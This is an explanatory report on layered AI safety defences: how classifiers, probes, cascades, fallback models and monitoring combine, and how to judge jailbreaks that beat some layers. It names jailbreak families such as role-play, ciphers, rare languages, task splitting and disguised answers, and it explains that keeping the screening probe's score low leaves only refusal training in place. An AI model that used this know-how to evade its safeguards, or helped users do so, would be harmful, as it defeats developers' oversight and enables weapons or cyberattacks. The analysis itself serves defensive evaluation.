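# When a jailbreak beats one safeguard and the others hold: judging the partial robustness of layered AI defences

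## What layered safeguards are and why they fail in part

Layered safeguards are the separate mechanisms an AI developer uses to try to stop people from doing serious harm with a language model. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to answer requests in writing, and the strongest ones can also write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests. They also run other programs that screen its inputs and outputs, review past conversations for signs of misuse, and close the accounts of people they catch. Each of these mechanisms is a *safeguard layer*. Every layer fails some of the time, and cases are hard to judge when one layer has failed and another has held.

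### What developers try to prevent

The harms at issue are a small part of what a chatbot might get wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most developers' published safety frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. OpenAI likewise tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of its recent models. Jailbreaks matter most when a person wants the model's help with a weapon or an intrusion.

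Much of the relevant knowledge is dual use, needed by defenders as well as attackers, so Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. It prohibits help with ransomware or with sabotage of power and water systems. It also blocks the general public from getting help with writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), although hired security testers write them every week. It treats searching for flaws that other tools already find as low risk, and ordinary debugging and patching as benign. Biology has the same problem. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a question about weaknesses in a country's response to biological threats, which a student, a health official or an attacker might ask. Rules about what to allow therefore forbid some legitimate work, and a safeguard that tries to enforce them will wrongly block some requests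 and wrongly allow others.

### Jailbreaks and the limits of refusal training

Refusal training changes the model itself. People rate sample answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they rated well, which include refusals of dangerous requests. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past at least one safeguard meant to stop a prohibited use. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes it as wrapping the forbidden request in additional content that tricks the system into answering. Methods listed in *Explained*, Kumari's newspaper guide to the subject, include role-play, coded language, odd spellings, translation, and conversations that begin with ordinary questions and drift towards the harmful one. Bengio and colleagues add splitting a harmful task into pieces that each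 look innocent.

According to Kumari, jailbreaks work on models trained to refuse harmful instructions because developers also train them to follow instructions, and a jailbreak exploits cases where the two goals conflict. CNAS gives a more general reason, which is that training on a finite set of examples produces only an approximate boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse. Better examples sharpen the boundary, but no model generalises perfectly, so a model will treat some harmful prompts as requests to answer. As one symptom, Bengio and colleagues report that chatbots are more likely to do harmful things in languages that were rare in their training data.

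Developers train models on known jailbreaks, a method called adversarial training. This helps, but they need an example of a failure before they can train against it, so attackers can exploit a new jailbreak before developers respond.

No major developer therefore relies on refusal training alone. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) finds agreement across the recent literature that work on the model alone cannot make prompts secure, and says that the large laboratories have converged on placing safeguards in the model, the surrounding application and the monitoring. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes stacking interventions "to create safety through redundancy". This is usually called defence in depth. Bengio and colleagues define it as several independent and overlapping layers, so that if one fails the others still work.

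Independence is important in that definition because an additional layer helps to the extent that it makes its mistakes on different prompts from the other layers. The screening programs that developers put around a model also learned their boundaries from examples, so CNAS's argument applies to them as much as to the model.

### The path of one request

Suppose a user uses a jailbreak to ask for working ransomware, software that locks a victim's files for extortion. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of how attacks and defences combine, distinguishes six stages at which a defence can act, from the training data to the finished answer. Systems differ in their details, but the request's path described below is typical of a large commercial service.

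The developer decides what an account may do before the user types anything. Some companies reserve certain capabilities for customers whose identity and purpose they have checked. Developers apply the full set of safeguards to an anonymous new customer but can loosen them for other accounts. Anthropic, for example, lets some users work with models whose output its classifiers do not restrict.

The prompt then goes to an input classifier, a smaller AI system that sorts text into what may pass and what may not. If it flags the request for ransomware, the main model never answers it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a milder response for Claude Fable 5, which the company released to the public in June 2026. The user gets a notice, and an older model handles the request instead. Some systems also alter the prompt at this point, for instance by adding safety instructions.

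If the prompt passes, it reaches the model, which has been trained to refuse harmful requests. The model may decline, or give general information and leave out the dangerous part. Some developers also monitor the model's internal computations at this stage for patterns that tend to accompany harmful answers.

If the model starts to write the ransomware, an output classifier examines the text. It has an advantage over the input classifier because the answer may contain recognisable malicious code, however cleverly the user disguised the question. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that output controls can act while the model is writing or after it has finished. If the service shows the answer word by word, a classifier that acts late may cut off the reply only after the user has read the first part.

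The safeguards described so far act within seconds, while offline monitoring reviews conversations afterwards. Anthropic uses more powerful classifiers for this review than for live screening, in order to find jailbreaks and attempts at them. Reviewers can also look for patterns across many conversations, which no check on a single exchange can do, but they cannot take back an answer. The developer responds to their findings with account action, which means warning the user or restricting or closing the account. A ban doesn't remove text the user has already copied, but it stops further attempts from that account, and attackers usually need a great many attempts.

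### When one layer misses and another holds

The jailbreak might only partly work. The input classifier lets the prompt through, and the model, which would have refused the plain request, begins to write the program. The output classifier then cuts the reply off after a few lines, so the user gets no working program.

A *layer miss* occurs when one layer fails to act on a request or answer it was meant to stop, which happens twice in this story. The overall outcome is a *partial defeat*, meaning that at least one layer missed but another stopped the harmful result, weakened it or caught the user. In a *complete defeat*, every layer misses and the attacker gets usable prohibited help without timely detection.

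When a jailbreak beats one safeguard and the others hold, the result could be seen as a failure of the safeguards, a success, or a warning. Deciding which became pressing in June 2026, when a reported bypass led the US to impose export controls and Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 from all users for almost three weeks, with the severity of the bypass still in dispute.

A developer who installs several layers expects each of them to miss sometimes, so it is a mistake to treat every miss as a breach, even though somebody did get the model to do what its developer had trained it not to do. In CNAS's view, jailbreaks should surprise nobody, and what matters is how much risk a given one poses. That risk depends largely on *capability gain* (also called uplift), which is what the jailbreak gives an attacker beyond the tools already available to them. A technique that extracts a program anyone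 can download beats a safeguard but gives the attacker very little.

A classifier's failure can also be minor. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that truly dangerous ones are harder to get through. It calls this a safety margin. A jailbreak that works only on requests within this margin has bypassed the classifier without unlocking anything the developer was worried about. Anthropic benefits from this distinction, because it makes some reported jailbreaks of its own models look minor. The distinction is still sound if someone other than the developer can check whether a given case falls within the margin.

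Treating every miss as a breach also leads to overblocking. The quickest response to a miss is to make the classifier stricter, but a stricter classifier produces more *false positives*, harmless requests that a safeguard blocks, such as a programmer's request for help with a bug. Anthropic openly accepted this tradeoff in biology, where it released Fable 5 with a very broad classifier and then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules to let benign uses through. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) suggests letting a classifier's alarm trigger closer scrutiny of a request instead of an automatic block.

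The mistake often comes from misreading the *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts that a judge, human or automated, counts as successful. The rate means little unless the reader knows who judged the attempts and which system was attacked. Suppose a technique gets the model to write the forbidden answer in 80 of 100 attempts, and the output classifier stops 79 of those 80 answers. The attack success rate is then 80 per cent against the model alone and 1 per cent against the whole system. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the larger one will think the system has almost no protection.

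A reader who sees only the smaller one is liable to the opposite mistake, which is to take every saved case as proof of safety. Attackers who fail can try again. If each attempt succeeded with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.01$, the chance of at least one break is about 10 per cent after ten attempts and 63 per cent after a hundred, unless the developer closes the account first. Real attempts are not independent. A classifier that has stopped a prompt once will probably stop it again, while an attacker who learns from each failure may succeed more often than the formula predicts. Even so, a success rate should be reported with the number of attempts it covers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance of a break within one attempt.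 A chart in Bengio and colleagues, on the related problem of instructions hidden in material that a model reads, counts successes within ten attempts, so the two should not be compared directly.

An *adaptive* attacker learns from failure and changes the attack in response to the defence in place. Many tests don't include such attackers. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which presents a defence that rewrites prompts, distinguishes attackers who are unaware of a defence from those who know one is active, and states that its experiments, which use fixed attacks, directly measure only the unaware kind. In the ransomware case, the cut-off reply helps an adaptive attacker, who can infer from it that the model will write the program and that the remaining obstacle comes later.

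A save is also evidence only about the attack that took place. An *attack family* is a group of jailbreaks that work for the same reason, whatever their wording. Ciphers, odd spellings and rare languages look different but plausibly belong to one family, because the model can still understand the request but the wording no longer resembles what the safeguards learned to recognise. Splitting a task across several innocent-looking conversations belongs to a different family, because it works by keeping the harm out of any single exchange. An output classifier might stop every disguised request for ransomware but pass every piece of a request that had been split up. Only the later review would then have much chance of catching it.

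Calling a jailbreak "non-universal" can be falsely reassuring, just as a blocked reply can. A *universal jailbreak* is one technique that works on most prohibited requests in a domain, though the threshold varies by organisation. Anthropic's plan for its safeguards focuses most on techniques that extract detailed and accurate answers to the majority of questions in a domain, while CNAS requires the same added text to work on many different requests, possibly in unrelated domains. A jailbreak that falls short of either standard can still be dangerous if it is aimed at a high-risk domain, as AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* points out.

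Bengio and colleagues caution that finding no risks in testing does not mean the risks are low, particularly if the testers had little time or access. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, includes a similar caution in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that a jailbreak rated zero may still be harmful and should not be ignored, and that platforms handle it under their standard practices.

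In the ransomware case, one blocked reply is weak evidence either way. It would be far more useful to know how often the output classifier stops the same request disguised in other ways, and whether it still does once the attacker knows about the classifier.

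## How the layers are built and combined

How well a safeguard handles disguised requests depends a good deal on what text it is given. For example, an output classifier that isn't given the question may not recognise a harmful answer written in a code that the question defined.

| Layer | What it reads | When it acts | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity-based access | The customer's verified identity and purpose | Before any request | Prevents, by withholding a capability |
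| Input classifier | The prompt | Before the model answers | Prevents |
| Refusal training | The whole conversation | As the model writes | Prevents |
| Output classifier | The answer | As the model writes | Prevents, except for text already shown |
| Exchange classifier | The prompt and the answer together | Before and during the answer | Prevents, except for text already shown |
| Probe | The model's internal activations | As the model writes | Prevents if it can block; otherwise only triggers a closer look |
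| Fallback to a weaker model | Nothing | After a classifier flags a request | Reduces what the user can get |
| Offline monitoring | Stored conversations, many at a time | Afterwards | Detects |
| Account enforcement | The findings of monitoring | Afterwards | Prevents further attempts from that account |

### Training, access and monitoring

Refusal training may catch disguised requests that a small classifier misses, because the model has to understand a request in order to answer it. But the training generalises poorly. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to train harmful behaviour out of a model with examples of successful attacks, and found that the training did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from prose to computer code. They turned instead to separate classifiers, which a developer can also retrain without changing the model.

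Identity-based access takes account of who is asking, which the text of a request cannot establish. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers in place, and Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software, with the cybersecurity classifiers lifted. It also planned a programme for biologists that would lift the biology safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. This layer depends on the developer verifying facts about its users. The US export controls of June 2026 applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off every user because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time.

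Offline monitoring needs stored conversations. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic, including traffic from business customers, and cited attacks that span many requests as one reason. The company promises not to train new models on the data and to log every time a person looks at it. If monitoring leads to a ban, its effect depends on how hard it is to open another account, so a ban probably hinders an attacker more where the developer has checked identities than where an email address is enough.

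### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's 2025 design, Constitutional Classifiers, has an input classifier and an output classifier, either of which can block an exchange. A *constitution*, a list of rules in ordinary language, defines what the classifiers should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the harmful categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones include listing common medications and explaining school chemistry. Without the harmless categories, the classifiers would learn to treat the whole subject as forbidden.

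Sharma and colleagues used this constitution to manufacture training data, in four steps:

1. A *helpful-only* model, which has had no training to refuse, writes requests across all the categories, and then both harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model filters out any refusals that slipped in.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques.
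4. A model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks invents further attacks.

The researchers added a large pool of harmless text from contractors to teach the classifiers what ordinary use looks like. When a new danger appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate a new training set without waiting for real examples.

The input classifier is a language model that reads and classifies the whole prompt. Its training includes learning to block prompts that try to set up a code for the answer, because the output classifier does not receive the key to that code.

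The output classifier has a harder task, because users expect to read an answer while the model is still writing it. It therefore has to estimate, after each token (a word or piece of a word), whether the complete answer will turn out harmful. If $t_{1:T'}$ is the first $T'$ tokens of an answer of length $T$, and $y$ is 1 when the complete answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big).$$

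The sum penalises a wrong estimate at every position, so the classifier learns to make a firm estimate early. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ is the ordinary next-token prediction objective, weighted by $\lambda$, and preserves the classifier's ability to model language. When the estimate crosses a threshold, the service stops the answer. During testing, a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after that point. The layer failed even though the classifier had worked, which is a reason to test the running service as well as the classifier.

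The classifiers' refusal rates and running costs vary greatly between versions. The prototype that outside attackers tested for thousands of hours refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would make it useless as a product. A later version, with smaller models, a longer list of harmless categories and new thresholds, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. But a false-positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing which subjects the classifier covers, and this version covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to the prototype's wider constitution, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate on real traffic was about 1.74 per cent.

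### The 2026 successor

Continued testing revealed two kinds of attack that the pair of classifiers handled badly. In one, attackers scattered fragments of a harmful request through harmless material, so the input classifier did not flag it. In the other, they got the model to disguise its answer so that the output classifier could not interpret it without the question. Both attacks work because each classifier reads only half of the exchange. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the prompt and then checks the answer in that context, in batches of tokens, as the model writes.

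The researchers used the exchange classifier alone, in place of the pair, which roughly halved the rate at which attackers found serious holes. The two systems protected different Claude models, though the researchers doubt that this affected the comparison much. The exchange classifier used about 50 per cent more computing than the pair, because it read answers with a larger model than the old output classifier did.

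To cut that cost they arranged two exchange classifiers in a *cascade*. A small one reads all the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, which decides whether to refuse. A false alarm from the small classifier costs a little computing and the user never notices it, so the researchers could set it to flag very freely. It sent about 10 per cent of traffic onward. Since it was about a third of the size of the larger classifier, but ran on everything, it accounted for most of the bill:

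$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{3}\times 1}{\tfrac{1}{3}\times 1 + 1\times 0.1} \approx 77\%.$$

The obvious next saving was a cheaper screen, and the cheapest available is a *linear probe*. As a language model processes each token it computes a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for harm:

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b),$$

where $\psi_t$ stands for the activations at token $t$, $W$ and $b$ are what the probe learns, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability. The model has computed the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on a mid-sized open model, against about 8 billion for a small separate classifier, a difference of some 20,000 times.

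Training a probe to work mid-answer raises a problem that the 2025 formula also has. Suppose two answers share the same innocent opening, and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. The label for the dangerous answer covers all of it, including the opening, so ordinary training pulls the probe towards a score of 50 per cent on text that is perfectly harmless. Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. They averaged the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not set off an alarm. They also weighted each position by how harmful the probe currently rates it:

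$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score before squeezing and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weight concentrates. Positions with low scores then hardly count, and the probe can call the innocent opening innocent without penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless answer gets a heavy weight and a large correction. That suits the job, since in use a single alarm cuts off everything that follows.

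In the finished system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 watches all traffic and passes about 5.5 per cent of it to an exchange classifier. For those cases the system combines the two scores,

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}},$$

and refuses if the result is high enough. Cunningham and colleagues compared the cost and refusals of all four designs, counting the computing cost of the input and output pair as 100.

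| Design | What decides | Computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Either one | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | The larger classifier, if the smaller one escalates | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | A joint score, if the probe escalates | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The paper's 40-fold saving in compute is measured against the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four systems. Compared with the original pair of classifiers, the saving is nearer 29-fold. If the original pair added roughly 24 per cent to the compute needed to run a model, the new system should add about 1 per cent. This estimate is approximate because the pair rebuilt for this comparison was not identical to the 2025 one.

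The improvement in the false positive rate is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 2025 figure of 0.38 per cent, but their rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073 per cent. The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade both refused less than the final system. These rates are also averages over all traffic, and the researchers noticed that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a chemist will probably be refused more often than average.

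OpenAI has used a similar structure with a different screen. Cunningham and colleagues, citing OpenAI's 2025 system cards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent, report that a fast classifier checks whether content concerns biology and forwards it, if so, to a second classifier that uses more compute. Anthropic's screen checks for signs of a jailbreak or of harm. A topic is presumably easier to recognise than an attack, and a screen that forwards everything about biology should miss few openly biological requests. Its weak point is a request that doesn't look like biology, which would never reach the second classifier.

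### Claude Fable 5

Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards follow the 2026 design. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a probe screens all traffic and sends anything that looks suspicious to a separate language model, and the two together determine whether to block it. Anthropic trained them on prohibited exchanges, altered to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most, and on attacks from its automated red-teamers (programs that search for ways past a safeguard). It weighted the data towards long tasks in which Fable 5 acts on a computer step by step, because those make large-scale abuse possible.

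Anthropic also had to define what counts as harmful, so it divides cyber use into four categories. It classes uses as *prohibited* based on how much more they help attackers than defenders. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly do some of these things, such as testing whether an intruder could get past antivirus software, but it blocks them because the potential for harm is high and real attacks often involve them. *High-risk dual use*, such as breaking into a system to test it, can be legitimate or criminal depending on who is doing it and under what authority. A classifier can't reliably determine that from text, and Anthropic expects to keep blocking this category until it has better ways to limit access to people it has checked.

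The line between high-risk and *low-risk dual use* moves over time. Finding a software flaw is low risk only if other widely available models could find it too, so the same request can change from high to low risk when a competitor releases a better model. A classifier probably can't learn this boundary exactly, because the prompt contains no information about how hard the flaw is to find.

This partly explains the size of Anthropic's safety margin. The company can widen or narrow the margin by moving the classifier's threshold, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expects to allow many low-risk requests but says that it still blocks a large fraction of them. Even in the fourth category, *benign use*, it expects some blocks and counts them as false positives. (Anthropic later allowed some searching for vulnerabilities in the successor model, Fable 5.1.)

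The margin was even cruder in biology and chemistry, where most requests triggered the safeguards at launch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports triggering them by asking what protein is. Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions overall. That figure can't be compared directly with the earlier system's 0.05 per cent, because a session contains many requests and Fable 5's classifiers cover far more subjects. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the wider coverage substantially inconvenienced users.

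Falling back to an older model is less disruptive than refusing a flagged request. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 takes over flagged requests. Software developers who connect to Fable 5 directly get a refusal with a stated reason, unless they have chosen fallback. Telling users about the switch matters. Anthropic first planned to degrade answers silently when people asked for help with building frontier language models, but dropped the idea within days after researchers objected. Even visible switching makes the model harder to evaluate. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

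Fallback works as a safeguard only to the extent that the weaker model cannot carry out the harmful request itself. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete these high-risk requests, but the model sometimes succeeded at one such task in Anthropic's own tests. With safeguards off, Opus 4.8 produced a complete working exploit for the Firefox browser's code engine in 8.8 per cent of trials, against 88.4 per cent for Mythos 5, in a test setting that lacked some of the browser's defences. In a case like this, fallback would therefore remove most of the capability, and Opus 4.8's own training and safeguards would have to guard against the rest.

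The timing of safeguards is also less clear-cut in long tasks than in a chat. In a test where the model had up to 300 turns to build exploits, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns, by which point the model had usually done some of the work.

### Independent blocking and escalation

Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 designs each combine two detectors, but in nearly opposite ways. To illustrate the difference, suppose that each detector misses 10 per cent of harmful requests and that the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other.

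If either detector can block alone, as in the 2025 design, a harmful request gets through only when both miss:

$$0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%.$$

Now suppose that a cheap detector decides whether an expensive one looks at all, and that only the expensive one can refuse. To stop a harmful request, both have to catch it. One miss by either is enough to let it through:

$$1 - 0.9 \times 0.9 = 19\%.$$

The same two detectors give a miss rate of 1 per cent or 19 per cent, depending on how the developer combines them. Escalation gives a higher miss rate than either detector has alone.

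False positives move the other way. Suppose each detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless requests, again independently. When either can block, a harmless request has to survive both, and the system wrongly refuses

$$1 - 0.99 \times 0.99 \approx 2\%.$$

With escalation, both have to make the same mistake before the user notices anything:

$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.01\%.$$

So the comparison between 1 and 19 per cent makes escalation look a little worse than it is, because it ignores a two-hundredfold difference in wrongful refusals. A developer can give up some of that advantage by setting the detectors to flag more readily, which reduces their misses. Sharma and colleagues faced the opposite constraint, because either of their two classifiers could block. They had to choose both thresholds together to keep the whole system's false positives within a limit, which makes each classifier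 more lenient than it would be alone.

A sensible cascade also doesn't give its two stages equal miss rates. If the cheap detector flags so freely that it misses only 1 per cent of harmful requests, the system misses

$$1 - 0.99 \times 0.9 = 10.9\%,$$

which is barely worse than the expensive detector running on everything, at a fraction of the cost. That is the case for a cascade, and it is a good one. It is a case about money and false positives, however. At fixed thresholds, putting a screen in front of a classifier cannot make the pair catch anything that the classifier would have missed.

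Whether or not the detectors' misses are independent, a system with escalation misses at least as many requests as its worse detector, and a system in which either detector can block misses no more than its better one. The overlap between the detectors' misses determines how far the system's miss rate is from that limit. If each detector missed 10 per cent of requests and they were the same requests, both arrangements would also miss 10 per cent.

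The joint score in the 2026 system makes it a hybrid. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the system refuses when the combined score is above zero, and that the probe escalates when its own score is above −1. An attack that fools only the classifier might leave the probe at +2 and the classifier at −2. The combined score is $0.55 \times 2 - 0.45 \times 2 = 0.2$, so the system refuses, although the classifier alone would have let the request pass. An attack that fools only the probe might leave it at −3, which is too low to escalate, so the classifier never runs. The classifier would have scored the request +8, giving a combined score of 1.95 and a refusal. The probe can therefore make up for a miss by the classifier, but the classifier cannot make up for a serious miss by the probe.

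For this reason, the number of components in a safeguard system is a poor guide to the number of layers. A better test is whether each component could still act if all the others had missed. An input classifier and an output classifier both pass if each can block. In Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, the probe, the language model that gives the second look and the fallback to Opus 4.8 amount to one layer, because the second look runs only if the probe triggers it and the fallback happens only after a flag. An attacker who keeps the probe's score low has to beat only the model's refusal training to get an answer, and after that only monitoring can catch the misuse.

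## What counts as a partial defeat and what counts as a complete one

A jailbreak completely defeats a layered defence only if it gets past every layer, the help it produces is usable, and no timely detection follows. Getting past a classifier and the model's refusal training is therefore not necessarily a complete defeat. Help is *usable* if it is accurate and complete enough to act on. Detection is *timely* if it comes early enough to prevent the harm, which may mean within minutes or within months.

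A layer misses only when it lets through something it was meant to stop and had a chance to stop. If the model refuses a request, the output classifier has nothing to flag, so the attempt doesn't test that classifier. Some classifiers also block harmless requests close to the harmful ones as a safety margin, and letting one of those through isn't a miss either.

The definitions of partial and complete defeat don't cover a jailbreak that gets past every layer but produces a useless answer, either because it confused the model or because the model never knew the answer. Researchers call this an empty jailbreak. It isn't a complete defeat, because the answer is useless, but it isn't a partial one either, because no safeguard prevented the harm and the next model may know the answer.

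Developers may define a jailbreak more narrowly. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak of Fable 5 would have to bypass its core safeguards and give meaningful help with a high-risk activity, which is close to a complete defeat. Under the definitions above, persuading the model not to refuse is already a jailbreak, and it is a partial defeat if the classifiers then block the answer.

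### Four senses of "partial"

People may call a jailbreak partial because of the layers (some missed it and others held), the content (the model answered, but vaguely or wrongly), the scope (the technique works on only one topic or one model) or the timing (the developer caught the user, but only after they got the answer). One attempt can be partial in some of these senses and complete in others.

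A vague or incomplete answer is hard to interpret without knowing its cause. The defeat is partial if safety training led the model to leave out the dangerous step, because that layer weakened the result, but the jailbreak was empty if the model didn't know the step. The two answers could be identical, so a tester has to know what the same model would have written with its safeguards off to tell them apart. Usually only the developer can find that out.

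Whether a defeat is partial depends on the outcome of an attempt, not on the scope of the technique. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, found that prompts asking for an answer in an abstract technical format got full compliance from GPT-5 in 61 per cent of attempts and from Claude Sonnet 4 in 24 per cent. The lower figure doesn't matter to an attacker who can use GPT-5. A technique with a narrow scope can therefore still produce a complete defeat.

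### Four hard cases

If the output classifier cuts an answer off halfway, as in the ransomware example, the defeat is normally partial. The remaining harm depends on what the attacker received before the cut. Half a program usually doesn't run, but the first half of a set of instructions may include the part that the attacker could not have worked out alone. The attacker can also ask again for the missing half, or try to get another model to finish the fragment. If the first half was enough to act on, the defeat is complete, even though the log records a block. A service can avoid this by checking the whole answer before showing any of it, but users then have to wait longer.

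The fallback case is mostly a problem of evidence, because a tester may not know which model replied. When a classifier flags a dangerous request sent to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 writes the reply instead. If that reply looks helpful, the tester may report a jailbreak of Fable 5 even though its classifiers held. If the reply does contain prohibited help, the tester has beaten Opus 4.8's safeguards, and the possible harm is limited to what Opus 4.8 can do. The same confusion can be falsely reassuring, because a tester may take a poor answer from Opus 4.8 as evidence that the jailbreak degrades Fable 5's work.

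Before Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, even professional testers could not readily tell which model they were getting, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic's help pages now describe a label that names the model that answered, which is Opus 5 for blocked biology requests and Opus 4.8 for blocked cybersecurity requests. Testers can still easily misidentify the model. When a conversation with Opus 5 triggers a similar switch, it stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, so even harmless later questions go to that model. A testing script that saves only the text of each reply will also lose the label.

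Suppose an attacker splits a task into twenty innocent-looking questions, asks them in separate conversations and combines the answers outside the system. No layer was meant to stop any of the questions individually, but the defence should be judged on the whole set, because the assembled answer is what does the harm. By that standard, every layer that reads a single exchange missed the attack. The defeat is partial if monitoring connects the questions in time and complete if it doesn't, in which case the developer's records contain twenty conversations that look ordinary. No single company's monitoring could connect questions spread across several companies' models. The harm is limited because somebody has to know how to divide the task and reassemble it, and a person who knows that much may have gained little from the model.

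The last case is a ban that comes an hour after a usable answer. The preventive layers all failed but monitoring worked, so the severity of the defeat depends on whether an hour was soon enough. An attacker can send a phishing email or release ransomware within an hour, so in those cases the defeat is complete. A biological weapon would probably take far longer to make, which leaves time to intervene. But the ban alone wouldn't stop the attacker from making one, so the developer would have to alert people who can act. Losing the account might still hamper someone attempting a long and unfamiliar task, because they are likely to have follow-up questions.

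Published tests often leave out account bans. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) excluded commercial models partly because harmful queries often got accounts suspended, and interrupted runs could have biased the results. That was reasonable in a study of how to score answers, but the study's success rates therefore don't measure the effect of account bans, a layer that evidently had some effect.

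### Yes-or-no and graded scoring

Most published success rates are based on a single yes-or-no judgement of each attempt. *SoK* defines success with a function that takes the model's answer and the original harmful request, and returns "true" if the answer fulfils the request's malicious intent. The function doesn't receive the disguised prompt, because the disguise may have changed the request beyond recognition. This is enough to decide whether the model complied, but it doesn't record whether the answer was only partly useful or whether the attacker was banned the next day.

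Graded scales can record partial defeats, but they differ in what they measure. Schwinn and colleagues used five levels, from outright refusal to full compliance. They counted an answer as harmful if it reached the third level, where the model gives some relevant information but with significant caveats or gaps. Their raters judged compliance and ignored correctness, so malicious code that would never run could still get the top score. A high score on this scale therefore shows that refusal training failed, but it can't distinguish a complete defeat from a jailbreak that produces nothing usable.

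Dhahbi and Thimmaraju's study shows how much the scoring rule can change a result. They model a request as passing four checkpoints, with one for tell-tale words and one for harmful intent at both the input and output stages. They devised 13 techniques, each aimed at one checkpoint, and applied them to 81 harmful requests from public test sets. This gave 3,312 test cases across GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each a single prompt. An automated judge sorted the answers into four levels.

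| Level | Answer | Weight | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Refuses and gives nothing useful | 0 | 28.7% |
| 1 | Refuses but reveals specific details | 1/3 | about 7% |
| 2 | Gives most of the requested information | 2/3 | 41.7% |
| 3 | Complies fully | 1 | 22.6% |

(The paper presents 41.7 per cent as the share for levels 1 and 2 together, but its other totals only work if that figure is level 2 alone. The 7 per cent is what remains.)

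The yes-or-no success rate counts only level 3, so it is 22.6 per cent. The weighted rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.07 + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.417 + 1\times 0.226 \approx 52.7\%.$$

Almost all of the gap between the binary and weighted rates comes from level 2 answers, which contain most of the requested information but count as failed attacks on the binary measure. Counting them as successes would have raised the binary rate to 64.3 per cent. The choice of threshold therefore matters at least as much as the choice between binary and graded scoring. It matters most for prompts that present a harmful request as serving a respectable purpose, such as research or crime prevention. Against Claude Sonnet 4, these prompts scored 3 per cent on the binary measure and 45 per cent on the weighted one.

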